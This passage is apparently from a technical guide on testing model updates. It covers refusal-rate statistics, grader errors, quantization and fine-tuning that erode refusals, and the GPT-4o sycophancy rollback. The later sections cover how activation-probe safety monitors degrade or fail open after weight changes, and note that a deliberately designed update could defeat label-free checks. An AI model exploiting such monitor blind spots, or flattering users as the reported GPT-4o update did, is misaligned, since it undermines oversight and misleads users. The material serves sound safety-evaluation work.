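Most deployed models generate text partly at random, so a flip may be due to chance. Suppose a model refuses a borderline prompt in 90% of runs, both before and after an update. If each version runs once, the probability of a negative flip is 0.9 × 0.1 = 9%. A thousand such prompts would produce about 90 negative flips even though the refusal rate had not changed.

With ten runs per version, the team can compare refusal rates for each prompt instead. Ten runs of one prompt are not ten independent cases, so the team should average each prompt's runs and then calculate the confidence interval over prompts. In severe categories, an average may also be too lenient, because a user who sends that borderline prompt ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one answer. For those categories, the team might count a prompt as failed if any run answers it, using the same number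 of runs for both versions.

Even with randomness turned off, a minor change to the weights can change most of a model's replies. Kaya always selected the most probable next token, and 100 repeated replies from each of two models were identical. But storing the weights in 8 bits, which barely changed the probabilities the models gave to reference text, changed most of the replies. In three models, only 8%, 35% and 7% of replies stayed the same, and the grader's verdict changed for 9.6%, 10.1% and 3.0% of prompts. The overall rates of harmful replies moved by at most 1.2 percentage points, which is within chance. A different early token can push a borderline reply either way, so changed replies alone are weak evidence that an update had a real effect. The 8-bit copy is a useful baseline because it shows how many replies to expect to change when an update should hardly matter.

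Even the way prompts are batched can change a model's answers. In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) used a common 8-bit method that makes answers depend on which prompts the software processes together. In each of six models, the number of answers changed by regrouping the prompts was 57% to 119% of the number changed by moving to 8 bits. A team that freezes its prompts should therefore freeze the batches too.

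### Errors of the grader

Using the same grader for both versions does not guarantee a fair comparison. Let π be the true refusal rate, s the share of refusals that the grader recognises, and t the share of answers that it correctly labels as answers. The measured refusal rate is m = sπ + (1 − t)(1 − π). Abbas, Zia and Windridge show that the measured change is then

m_new − m_old = (s_old + t_old − 1)(π_new − π_old) + (s_new − s_old)π_new − (t_new − t_old)(1 − π_new).

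If s and t are the same for both versions, only the first term remains. If the grader also does better than chance, that term can make a real change look smaller, but it can't create or reverse one. The other two terms appear when the grader's error rates differ between versions. Suppose both versions refuse 95% of prompts, but the grader recognises 98% of the old model's refusals and only 90% of the new one's, because the new model phrases them differently. If the grader never mistakes an answer for a refusal, the measured rate falls from 93.1% to 85.5% although the true rate is the same. If the grader instead recognised more of the new model's refusals than the old one's, it could hide a real fall in the refusal rate.

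This happens with real graders. Abbas, Zia and Windridge studied eight models with fewer than two billion parameters. Their original grader looked for 30 phrases in the first 200 characters of a reply, and it found only a third of the refusals that human annotators identified. It missed some because one family of models used curly apostrophes, and others because the refusal began later in the reply. The annotated sample deliberately included 20 such replies, and without them the grader found 60%. A corrected version measured a 4.7-point fall in refusals after quantization to 4 bits. After calibration against the human labels, the estimated rise in harmful compliance was only 2.6 points. The human labels were not very reliable either. Before the two annotators settled their differences, their kappa on four classes was 0.38, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

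The scoring rule can determine whether a change appears to improve or worsen a model. On 2,000 questions about spotting false answers, quantization to 4 bits raised the accuracy of one of these models by 9.8 points when the scorer compared the average probability of the words in each option, but lowered it by 13.6 points when the model had to choose a lettered option. Both results were statistically significant.

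### Which cases get worse

Language models that improve or stay level on average usually get some cases wrong that they used to get right. An early study, *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri et al., 2024), took successive versions of open models and trained an adapter for the same task on each. From Llama 1 to Llama 2, accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text, hardly moved, from 72.74% to 72.91%. Yet 10.27% of all questions were negative flips, which the old model answered correctly and the new one did not. Negative flips were less common after a large improvement. When Phi 1.5 replaced Phi 1, accuracy on the same test rose from 32.38% to 69.76%, with 2.47% negative flips.

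Echterhoff and colleagues also tried to prevent flips by training the new adapter further. For each token, the adapter learned to imitate the new model's probabilities when its own prediction was already correct, and the old model's when it was wrong. On HellaSwag, this cut the negative flip rate for Llama 2 by about 40% and raised accuracy to 79.53%. However, negative flips increased slightly for the update from Phi 1.5 to Phi 2. Echterhoff and colleagues acknowledge that the new model may also learn the old one's biases, which is a safety risk.

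If developers could predict which cases an update would make worse, they could skip much of the testing. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) looked for a way to do this in five updates of open models: Qwen2 to 2.5, Qwen2.5 to 3, Llama 3 to 3.1, Mistral v0.2 to v0.3, and Gemma 1.1 to 2. They added the much larger step from Llama 2 to Llama 3 as a boundary case. They used MMLU-Pro and GPQA for multiple-choice questions, GSM8K and MATH for mathematics, and HumanEval and MBPP for code.

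Negative flips were common in all of them. In the five main updates, the rates were:

| Benchmark | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 24.7% | 29.3% |
| GPQA | 29.4% | 47.2% |
| GSM8K | 2.6% | 23.6% |
| MATH | 5.2% | 55.2% |
| HumanEval | 10.4% | 25.4% |
| MBPP | 10.1% | 14.0% |

These rates are shares of the cases that the old model got right, so they aren't comparable with the figures from Echterhoff and colleagues. From Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, for example, 365 of 1,245 correct MMLU-Pro answers became wrong, which is 29.3% of the correct answers but only 12.2% of all 3,000 questions. The Mistral update has the highest rate in the table. The new model failed 248 of the 449 problems that the old one had solved, while accuracy rose by 1.8 points.

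Sheng and Lu tested several signals that might predict flips. Confidence is roughly the probability the new model assigns to its own answer. Likelihood drift measures how differently the two versions rate the probability of the same reply, and representation drift measures how far the activations moved. They predicted flips from confidence alone, added one signal at a time, and recorded the change in AUROC on held-out cases. Confidence did best on multiple-choice questions, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.85 on MMLU-Pro, and was usually enough on GSM8K. Likelihood drift helped in three of the five updates on MATH, and it and a related measure helped most often on code. No signal was best for every task or every update, and combining several rarely beat the best one.

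The results also depended on knowing which answers the old model had got right. Without this information, the AUROC of confidence on MMLU-Pro fell to between 0.59 and 0.63, probably because confidence is also low on questions that both versions get wrong. Sheng and Lu then tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. Accuracy clearly improved in only one of three examples chosen after the fact, by 1.8 points on a set of 164 programming problems. None of the benchmarks measured refusals, so a safety team has even less reason to replace the full test with a prediction.

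### Fine-tuning on harmless data

Companies often fine-tune a model on their own data. *Fine-tuning aligned language models compromises safety, even when users do not intend to!* (Qi et al., 2023) reports that this can make the model less safe even when the data contains nothing harmful. A plausible reason is that a set of coding examples, for instance, rewards the model for doing what the user asks and contains no refusals, so nothing in the training preserves the model's tendency to refuse.

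A useful test therefore has to include harmless data. *Q-resafe* (2025), a study of quantized models, used three kinds of data: harmful instructions with harmful replies, ten hand-written examples that stress obedience without openly toxic content, and ordinary data meant to make the model more useful. Checking the training data for harmful content would catch only the first kind. If the coding assistant's company trains an adapter on its own code, it should repeat the refusal test with that adapter in place and the system prompt unchanged. A prompt that stresses obedience can itself weaken refusals, and the team would then mistake the prompt's effect for the adapter's.

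### Quantization and refusals

Quantization adds no training data, and people often check only whether the smaller model is still capable. Kaya compared 4-bit copies of three chat models, each with 3 to 4 billion parameters, with their originals. The effects went in opposite directions. When its replies already began compliantly, Qwen2.5-3B went on to produce harmful content for 18.0% of prompts before quantization and 24.2% after it. The outcome changed for 101 prompts and got worse for 68 of them. Human labels gave a larger increase of 19.4 points, with a wide interval of 6.0 to 33.4, and Kaya was the only labeller. Much of the disagreement between the two estimates came from replies that a length limit cut off just as the model started to comply.

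Llama-3.2-3B showed no such change, but its compliance with jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around refusals, fell from 45.0% before quantization to 34.8% after. In an exploratory comparison, the 4-bit copy also refused 5.7 percentage points more of the harmless requests written in the same style, so it had not simply become safer. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change in either test.

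Kaya then tested whether any change of that size to the weights would have had the same effect. He made six versions of each of the two affected models, either shuffling the rounding errors or replacing them with random noise of equal size. The average changes were only +0.4 and −1.1 points, so the effects depend on the particular rounding errors. Applying just half the real rounding error to Llama-3.2-3B made it 5.8 points less compliant but hardly changed the probabilities it assigned to ordinary text, so a team that checked only those probabilities would probably miss the effect.

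Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, found much larger losses. The study tested 51 combinations of model and format, using models of up to about 7 billion parameters. In nine of them, refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points while a standard quality score rose or fell by no more than 2 points. The largest drop in refusals was in a 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-1B made with a method called GPTQ, although the copy's quality score rose by 8.5 points. Seven of the nine used GPTQ or AWQ, another 4-bit method. Language models did all the grading, but all nine cases remained when a second model relabelled 11,470 replies.

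Different copies of the same model can give different results. Kadadekar's AWQ copy of Llama-3.2-3B refused 22.7 points less often than the original, whereas Kaya's AWQ copy complied with jailbreaks about as often as its original. This may be partly because the two used different prompts, but Kaya's results suggest that it is also because each conversion produces its own rounding errors. A published test of another 4-bit copy is therefore a poor substitute for testing the copy the company will run. An 8-bit copy is the safer choice where memory allows, since none of Kaya's 8-bit copies showed a significant change after correction for multiple tests. All these experiments used small models, so the effects may be larger or smaller in the much larger models behind commercial assistants.

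### The missing category in the GPT-4o update

OpenAI had no test for sycophancy when it released the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which it withdrew within days. OpenAI later said it had trained the update with a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Reinforcement learning makes highly rated replies more likely, and users sometimes prefer agreeable ones. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

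The checks before release shared this weakness. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm caused by malicious users. The trial with a small number of users relied on measures such as ratings and preferences, so a model trained to earn a thumbs-up would tend to do well. The instructions for hands-on testing didn't mention sycophancy, and some expert testers were more concerned about tone and style. Yet OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time. Its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy, and its researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance.

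OpenAI could have run the missing test with 300 prompts in which a user proposes an obviously rash plan. If the old model had endorsed 30 of the plans and the new one 60, with 40 prompts changing for the worse and 10 for the better, McNemar's statistic would have been (40 − 10)²/50 = 18, which is very unlikely to arise by chance. OpenAI released the update without this test to ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to the company's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Afterwards, it began adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process and promised to let problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality block a launch, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the trial results looked good.

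### Searching for differences that nobody listed

A new sycophancy test will catch sycophancy but may miss the next problem. Model diffing is a search for systematic differences between two models without a list of what to look for. One approach uses only their outputs. Both models reply to the same varied prompts, and another language model reads the replies and describes how they differ, for example that the new version praises the user's plan more often.

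Other methods identify internal features. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to break activations down into features, many of which people can interpret. A crosscoder learns one set of features for two models, so researchers can see which features belong to only one of them. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) extends this method to models with different architectures and modifies it to make features found in only one model easier to find. The coding assistant's team might need this if models A and B came from different developers, but it would need access to both models' activations.

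The internal methods are not clearly better at finding changes in behaviour. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches by whether the differences they reported generalised, how interesting they were, and how abstract they were. An improved method that used a language model to describe differences performed about as well as one based on sparse autoencoders, and its descriptions were typically more abstract. An abstract description such as "the new model agrees with users more" is easier to turn into a test category than a difference in particular words.

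Any difference found this way is only a lead. To check it, the team writes new prompts, runs both versions on them, and compares the results in pairs. It can't reuse the original prompts, since it chose to follow up the difference because it stood out on those prompts. Some false leads will still pass by chance. If a tool reported 50 differences and none were real, tests at the 5% level would confirm two or three on average.

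Internal measurements can give false alarms and can also miss real changes in behaviour. Earlier researchers found a single direction in the activations that controls much of a model's refusal behaviour. Kaya measured movement along it and found that several altered copies of Qwen2.5-3B had moved nearly as far as the ordinary 4-bit copy without becoming more compliant. Kadadekar compared the direction itself before and after quantization. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity stayed above 0.97 in every quantized copy tested this way, including some that had lost most of their refusals.

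## Whether activation probes still work after the weights change

Activation probes depend on one model's internal representations, but they perform well for the little compute they use. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that linear probes caught jailbreaks about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the main model.

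A linear probe flags a prompt if its score, w · h + b, reaches the threshold T. Here h is the list of activations at one layer, either for a single token or averaged over several. Developers usually standardise h first by subtracting each activation's average and dividing by its standard deviation, both measured on the training prompts. When model B replaces model A, h comes from model B, but the team still has the w, b, layer, standardisation numbers and T that were fitted to model A.

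Suppose a weight change moves a prompt's activations from h to h + d. The probe's new score is w · (h + d) + b, so it changes by w · d. If d is at right angles to w, the score stays the same, however long d is. If d has a component along w and is the same for every prompt, all the scores move by the same amount, as in the earlier table of invented scores, so the error rates change but the ranking doesn't. If d varies from prompt to prompt, the ranking can change too. A probe can therefore become stale by ranking prompts worse or by flagging the wrong share of them, and a test for one problem can miss the other.

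### How often the ranking gets worse

Duan measured the ranking using two open models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and four kinds of probe. Three of the probes detected harmful requests, personal information and high-stakes situations, respectively. The fourth, a "refusal-compliance" probe, separated unsafe requests from safe ones that merely sound unsafe. Duan fitted each probe at six layers on five random subsets of the training data, froze it, and then applied twelve updates to the model. Each combination of model, probe, update, layer and subset is a cell. The full design would have had 2 × 4 × 12 × 6 × 5 = 2,880 cells, but three kinds of quantized copy existed only for Qwen, which left 2,520.

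Before the full run, Duan decided that a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05 would count as a big drop, and that a probe with an AUROC below 0.70 after the update would count as unusable.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Big drop | Below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit or 4-bit weights (bitsandbytes) | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPTQ or AWQ | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| 8-bit weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
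| LoRA adapter, run beside the model | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| LoRA adapter, merged into the model | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| LoRA adapter on a 4-bit model (QLoRA) | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.75% |

Of the 840 quantization cells, 1.9% had a big drop. With any cutoff for a big drop from 0.03 to 0.07, the share stayed below 7% for quantization and above 35% for each kind of fine-tuning. Merging an adapter made almost no difference, and the merged and unmerged versions had big drops in nearly the same cells, so the cause is the change to the weights, not the way the operator serves them.

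Duan suggests that quantization does little harm to probes because it is designed to preserve what the model computes, while fine-tuning is not. But a probe that still works after quantization is no evidence that the model still refuses as it did before. In Kadadekar's tests, refusals sometimes collapsed in 4-bit copies.

The number of cells makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The 720 unmerged LoRA cells come from only six fine-tuned models, because Duan trained three adapters for each of two models and tested many probes on each fine-tuned model. The merged cells reuse the same adapters. Duan also trained the safety adapter with three random seeds, and the median change in AUROC varied by at most 0.024. That rules out one unusual training run as the explanation, but a company's own fine-tuning data may affect its probes quite differently.

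### Differences between probes

The personal-information probes degraded most often, with a big drop in 57.1% of cells, compared with 35.9% for harmful requests, 21.0% for high-stakes situations and 7.9% for refusal-compliance. Duan offers two reasons why the personal-information probes did worst. The presence of a phone number or an address is a fine detail of the text, which fine-tuning may displace more easily than a broad topic such as harm. Two of the seven fine-tuning conditions also trained the model to remove personal information, which probably changed the activations that the probes used.

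By that logic, training on refusals should have damaged the refusal-compliance probe, yet that probe was the most stable of the four. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* reports a different result for the same model, Qwen2.5-7B. Fine-tuning it on 256 or 512 examples of refusals lowered the AUROC of ordinary probes by 0.048 to 0.081. Those probes were trained on XSTest, the set of safe and unsafe prompts that Duan also used for refusal-compliance. A team therefore can't assume that its probe will still work after fine-tuning just because Duan found that kind of probe to be stable.

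AUROC can also understate the damage at strict thresholds. It averages over all pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, while a threshold that flags 1% of harmless prompts depends only on the highest-scoring harmless ones. The high-stakes probes lost a median of 0.014 in AUROC, but their recall at a 1% false-positive rate fell by a median of 11.7 percentage points. For the harmful-request probes, the losses were 0.024 in AUROC and 10 points in recall.

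### The signal moves

A probe can't be repaired if fine-tuning has erased the information it needs. Duan tested for this by training new probes on the updated models in 42 cells. The new probes recovered a median of 98.1% of the lost AUROC. For example, the updated models still represented the difference between harmful and harmless prompts, but the old probe's w was no longer aligned with it.

Duan then tried to predict which probes an update would damage, without running them on the updated model. The predictor used the kind of update, the monitor, the layer, the probe's original accuracy, and geometric measures such as the distance between the average activations of the two classes. Duan compared it with simple lookup tables of past averages, using a rank correlation in which 1 means the predicted order of damage is perfect. When the test updates belonged to a family missing from the training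 data, the predictor scored 0.72 and the best table 0.58. When the test model was missing from the training data, the scores were 0.67 and 0.64, and the difference fell short of the margin Duan had set beforehand. The study included only two models, so the predictor had little data on how models differ.

A team that could recheck only 30% of its cells would find up to 38 percentage points more of the big drops by ranking the cells with the predictor than by using the simpler methods. This could help a provider that hosts thousands of customers' adapters, each with several probes. The coding assistant has one probe, and running it on a few thousand prompts is easier than predicting the result.

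### What happens to a frozen threshold

Duan did not report what share of harmless prompts a probe flags when the threshold T is kept fixed. Shire and Kim measured this by freezing both the probe and a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless prompts on the old model. None of the 18 cells in their main set met Duan's criteria for a stale probe, but the false-positive rate at least doubled in ten of them and fell by more than half in one.

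These are some of the cells. The change in the false-positive rate is an average over 1,000 random splits of the harmless prompts, so it differs slightly from the ratio of the average rates.

| Update | Change in false-positive rate | True-positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruct | × 17.4 | 0.396 to 0.791 | 0.917 to 0.911 |
| OLMo-2 7B, base to first stage of instruction training | × 5.9 | 0.710 to 0.898 | 0.973 to 0.976 |
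| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | × 3.2 | 0.420 to 0.570 | 0.916 to 0.916 |
| Tulu-3 8B, last stage of training | × 0.9 | 0.828 to 0.814 | 0.987 to 0.987 |
| Mistral-7B Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | × 0.055 | 0.738 to 0.365 | 0.978 to 0.973 |

The first row is the worst case mentioned earlier, the rise from 1.01% to 15.12%. An operator would notice that quickly because customers would complain. The last row shows a more dangerous failure. The probe's true-positive rate fell from 73.8% to 36.5%, so it missed most of the harmful prompts it should have flagged. It also raised almost no false alarms, so an operator who watched only complaints would think the probe had improved. Only one of the 18 cells failed in this direction, which is too few to show how often it happens.

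In the study's first phase, six of the seven updates turned a base model, which has learned only to continue text, into one that follows instructions. The seventh was the Llama update in the table. Two of the seven were also tested on a second dataset, making nine tests in all, and the false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of them. The second phase tested nine updates, nearly all to models that already followed instructions. The rate at least doubled in two of these tests, fell by more than half in one, and changed less in the other six.

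The two phases differed in too many other ways to conclude from this that later updates are mostly harmless. In the first phase, the models received each prompt as raw text, and the probe averaged the activations of every token. In the second, the instruction-following models received it in their usual chat format, and the probe averaged the activations of only the tokens in the user's message. The datasets also differed, and Shire and Kim used a rule written in advance to choose the updates in the second phase but not in the first. They also repeated the second phase with probes that used only the last token, refitted at newly chosen layers. With these probes, one cell that had failed closed failed open instead, and none failed closed. So the same update can make one probe too strict and another too lenient.

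Fine-tuning for safety can move the threshold too. In a separate experiment, Shire and Kim trained adapters for Mistral-7B on general instructions and on a safety dataset, for equal numbers of steps. After the safety training, the probe's false-positive rate missed its target by five to six times as much as after the general training, measured on a logarithmic scale. At the worst layer, it reached 21 times the target after 25 steps. On average, harmless prompts had moved towards the side that the probe treats as harmful. Each adapter came from a single training run, so the exact ratio may be partly due to chance. Still, fine-tuning a model to refuse more may not improve its other safety layers.

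### How a shift turns 1% into 15%

A small calculation explains most of this. Suppose that the scores of harmless prompts follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. To flag 1% of them, T has to be at 2.33. If the update adds δ to every score, the new false-positive rate is

1 − Φ(2.33 − δ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. With δ = 1.3, T is only 1.03 standard deviations above the new mean, and 1 − Φ(1.03) is about 0.15. The rate has risen from 1% to 15%.

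Now suppose that harmful scores are also normal, with the same standard deviation and a mean of m. The difference between a random harmful score and a random harmless one has mean m and standard deviation √2, so

AUROC = Φ(m/√2).

Adding δ to both groups leaves the difference between their means at m, so the AUROC stays exactly the same. Setting m = 1.96 gives an AUROC of 0.917 and these rates:

| Shift δ | False-positive rate | True-positive rate |
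|---|---|---|
| −1.3 | 0.01% | 5% |
| −0.5 | 0.2% | 19% |
| 0 | 1% | 36% |
| +0.5 | 3.4% | 55% |
| +1.0 | 9.2% | 74% |
| +1.3 | 15% | 82% |

The worst Mistral cell had an AUROC of 0.917 before its update. The calculation predicts that that cell's true-positive rate will rise from 36% to 82%, and Shire and Kim measured a rise from 40% to 79%.

Strict thresholds are particularly sensitive because they lie in the thin tail of the distribution, where a shift of 0.27 standard deviations doubles a 1% rate. A probe set to flag 5% has T at 1.64, and the same shift of 1.3 raises its rate to about 37%. That means far more false alarms than the roughly 15% rate of a probe set to flag 1%, but it is seven times the target instead of fifteen. Of the 18 cells, six missed the twofold limits with a 5% target, compared with eleven with a 1% target.

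Updates can also change the spread of the scores. If every score's distance from the harmless mean grows by 50%, the order of the prompts stays the same, but T is now 2.33/1.5 = 1.55 standard deviations from that mean, and the probe flags 6% of harmless prompts. Shire and Kim tested both explanations on 63 combinations of update and layer from the second phase. A shift alone predicted the new false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 73% of them, and a shift plus a change in spread did so in 90.5%. In the 22 combinations where the rate had really changed, the figures were 41% and 77%, so even the better explanation is incomplete.

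This can happen even when only a small part of the activations' movement is in the probe's direction. In the safety fine-tuning experiment, the average movement of the activations for harmless prompts was almost at right angles to w (a cosine of about 0.04, where 0 is a right angle and 1 is the same direction). But the activations moved so far overall that even the small part of the movement along w shifted the scores.

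### Distilled models and rotated directions

Distillation trains a model on text written by a stronger model, and it usually changes the weights more than a small adapter does. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, then applied them unchanged to two successors of each base model, one distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and one trained by the original developer to follow instructions. The training prompts came from XSTest, in which safe and unsafe prompts share alarming words. For example, a safe prompt is about how to kill a Python process, and its unsafe counterpart is about how to kill a person.

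Tsatsos found that the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one turned by 17 to 35 degrees in the successors. AUROC changed little, by −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest and by −0.015 to +0.053 on OR-Bench.

Geometry explains part of this. If the direction turns by an angle θ and nothing else changes, the old probe keeps cos θ of the distance between the two groups, which is 87% at 30 degrees. In the normal model above, m would fall from 1.96 to 1.70 and the AUROC only from 0.917 to about 0.885. The old probe did better than this on the distilled models, keeping 88% to 98% of the separation that a new probe could find, possibly because some of the rotation was at right angles to w.

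So a large rotation can leave the ranking intact. The false-positive rate can also rise sharply when the representations barely change. Shire and Kim found that it more than tripled between Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, even though the two models' representations scored at least 0.993 out of 1 at every layer on a standard measure of similarity. Comparing two models' representations is therefore a poor substitute for running the probe.

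The threshold was less stable in Tsatsos's experiment too. With the threshold T at zero, the default for this kind of probe, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but are harmless. On the distilled models they flagged 38% to 68%. Nobody had chosen this threshold to give a particular false-positive rate, but a company that had accepted the earlier rate would have to recheck that rate after distillation.

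Tsatsos also trained a classifier that used only the text of the prompt. On XSTest it did much worse than the probes, with an AUROC of 0.73 against their 0.88 to 0.93. On OR-Bench it scored 0.64, close to the weakest probe's 0.67. Any decision to keep a probe should include this kind of comparison. A text-only classifier can't become outdated when the weights change, so it may be the better choice if it performs about as well.

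These results look much better than Duan's, and nobody has fully explained why. Tsatsos chose a good layer for each probe, as did Shire and Kim, while Duan counted all six layers equally. Shire and Kim saw AUROC fall by as much as 0.106 at layers other than the ones they chose. Duan's probes also used a single token, while the others averaged several. The median fall in Shire and Kim's own LoRA experiments was about 0.009, compared with Duan's 0.037, but they say their records can't separate the effects of the model, data, task and amount of training. All the models in these studies are far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

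### Estimating the new false-positive rate

A team can detect most threshold failures without labelling anything new. It needs the harmless prompts that it used to set T, their old scores, and access to the new model's activations. Shire and Kim's estimated-rate check compares the mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀ of the old scores with the mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁ of the new ones:

G = [1 − Φ((T − μ₁)/σ₁)] / [1 − Φ((T − μ₀)/σ₀)].

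G estimates the ratio of the new false-positive rate to the old one. The check raises an alarm if G is at least 2 or at most 0.5.

Suppose the coding assistant's harmless prompts had a mean score of −4.0 and a standard deviation of 2.0 with model A, and that T is 0.65. T is then 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, so the estimated rate is 1%. With model B the mean is −2.4 and the standard deviation is 2.2, so T is only 1.39 standard deviations above the mean. The estimated rate is now 8.3% and G is about 8, so the team knows it can't release model B with the old threshold.

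Shire and Kim compared this check with three others on 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer from the first phase. They counted a combination as damaged if its false-positive rate, measured on separate prompts, had at least doubled or at least halved.

| Check | Damaged cases flagged | Undamaged cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Duan's limits on AUROC | 1.9% | 0% |
| Estimated rate | 91.8% | 10.2% |
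| Counting the stored prompts that reach T | 93.6% | 11.4% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | 96.6% | 45.7% |

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test checks for any change in the distribution of scores, so it often flags changes that don't matter at the threshold T. Simple counting did about as well as the formula and is easier to explain to an auditor. Both are imprecise because only about ten of 1,000 stored prompts reach a 1% threshold. In the Qwen2.5-7B update, which damaged few layers, the formula found only about a third of the damaged ones.

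About two thirds of the 156 cases were damaged, so nearly all the alarms in the study were correct. If only one update in ten did such damage, half of the alarms would be false at the same error rates. That would be tolerable, since a false alarm requires little more from the team than a closer measurement.

Both methods use only harmless prompts. If an update lowers the probe's scores on harmful prompts but not on harmless ones, the false-positive rate stays the same while the probe catches fewer harmful prompts. The team therefore also has to run its labelled harmful prompts through the new model and measure the true-positive rate. An attacker who designs the update can defeat the label-free checks, so they protect only against accidental damage. Even then, the result is a statistical estimate, not a provable bound on the probe's decisions.

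### Repairing the threshold or the ranking

The four main repairs fix different things:

| Repair | What the team needs | Effect on ranking | Effect on the false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resetting T | stored harmless prompts | none | returns it to its target |
| Realignment | the same unlabelled prompts run through both models | restores most of what the update cost | often leaves it off target |
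| Refitting the probe | labelled prompts run through the new model | restores nearly all of it | needs a new T as well |
| Anchor-based probe | a different kind of probe, fitted before the update | reduces the loss in advance | still needs checking |

Resetting T takes the least work. The team runs its stored harmless prompts through the new model and sets T at the score that the top 1% reach. In all nine first-phase cells, this brought Shire and Kim's average false-positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. Those averages are over many random splits, but a company resets its threshold only once, so its result can be further from the target. With 1,000 stored prompts, the true false-positive rate at the new T will usually be between about 0.5% and 1.7%, and with 5,000, between about 0.7% and 1.3%.

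Resetting the threshold doesn't restore the old true-positive rate. In the worst Mistral cell, the probe caught 39.6% of harmful prompts before the update and 79.1% after it, but the increase came entirely from the lower effective threshold. After the reset, the probe caught 35.1%. Suppose the coding assistant's team resets T and finds that the probe flags 1% of harmless prompts but only 74% of harmful ones, short of the required 80%. The team can lower T until the probe flags 2% of harmless prompts, which is the limit. If the probe still catches too few harmful prompts, no threshold will meet both requirements, and the team needs a probe that ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones more reliably.

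The stored prompts should resemble the ones that customers send. Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, but it caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench, even though the model had not changed. The team should also protect the stored set from errors and tampering, because at a 1% target a handful of harmful prompts among 1,000 can push T far too high.

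The team could instead use live traffic, which is plentiful and current, to move T so that the probe flags the same share of traffic as before. This works only while the share of harmful requests stays constant. If misuse increases, this method makes the probe more lenient. When Shire and Kim raised the harmful share from 1% to 5%, the additional harmful prompts pushed T up, and the probes on one dataset then caught only about 21% to 23% of them.

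Realignment keeps the probe unchanged and changes its input. The team runs the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and fits a map M that converts the new activations into approximations of the old ones. The score becomes w · (Mh) + b. Duan tried this in 216 cells, of which 111 needed repair, and it repaired all 111 without new labels or a new probe. A cell counted as repaired if it recovered at least half of the lost AUROC, which is a fairly lenient standard, but many results were much better. For personal information, the best AUROC after realignment was 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. Maps fitted to mismatched pairs of activations made the probes worse, so the benefit came from matching the two representations.

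Shire and Kim found that realignment is less useful for the threshold. They tested two kinds of map in 27 cases. With ridge regression, which fits a general linear map and penalises large coefficients, the false-positive rate was more than a factor of 1.5 from its target in all 27. With a Procrustes map, which can only rotate or reflect the activations, this happened in 13. Ridge regression tends to pull its predictions towards the average, which could distort the extreme scores that determine a 1% rate, but their tests of that explanation gave mixed results. Their probes had kept their AUROC before realignment, so the experiment tested realignment's side effects more than Duan's claim. A team that realigns its probe should expect to reset T afterwards.

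Refitting the probe is the most direct way to repair its ranking, and it takes relatively little work when the labels describe prompts. Whether a prompt requests malware doesn't depend on which model reads it, so the team can reuse its old labels and only has to compute new activations. In Tsatsos's experiments, probes fitted to the successor had an AUROC 0.006 to 0.033 higher than those carried over. Refitting takes more work when the labels describe the model's replies, because model B will write different replies and someone has to label them. A refitted probe is also a new monitor with its own errors, so it needs the same checks as any other new monitor.

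### Probes that use anchors

The researchers behind *Relative Representations* changed what the probe takes as input. They chose a fixed set of examples, called anchors, and described each prompt by how close its activations are to theirs. For activations u and v, the distance is the angle between them:

arccos(u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)),

where ‖u‖ is the length of u. With 300 anchors, every prompt becomes a list of 300 angles, and an ordinary probe learns from those lists. In the main version of the method, u and v combine the activations from all the model's layers, so nobody has to choose one. Two models of different sizes still produce lists of the same length, so a probe trained on one can run on the other.

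In the refusal fine-tuning experiment, ordinary probes lost 4.8 to 9.8 points of AUROC across the two sizes of Qwen2.5. Anchor-based probes that combined six layers lost 3.3 to 4.2 points on the 3-billion-parameter model and 0.1 to 1.2 on the 7-billion-parameter one. But on the larger model, anchor-based probes that used only one layer mostly did worse than ordinary probes, losing up to 13 points.

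Recomputing the anchors' activations with the updated model didn't reliably help the combined probes and sometimes made them clearly worse, so keeping the original activations was the better choice in these tests. This suggests that the updates did something more complicated than rotate the whole representation, because a rotation would have preserved the angles between prompts and anchors when both were computed with the updated model.

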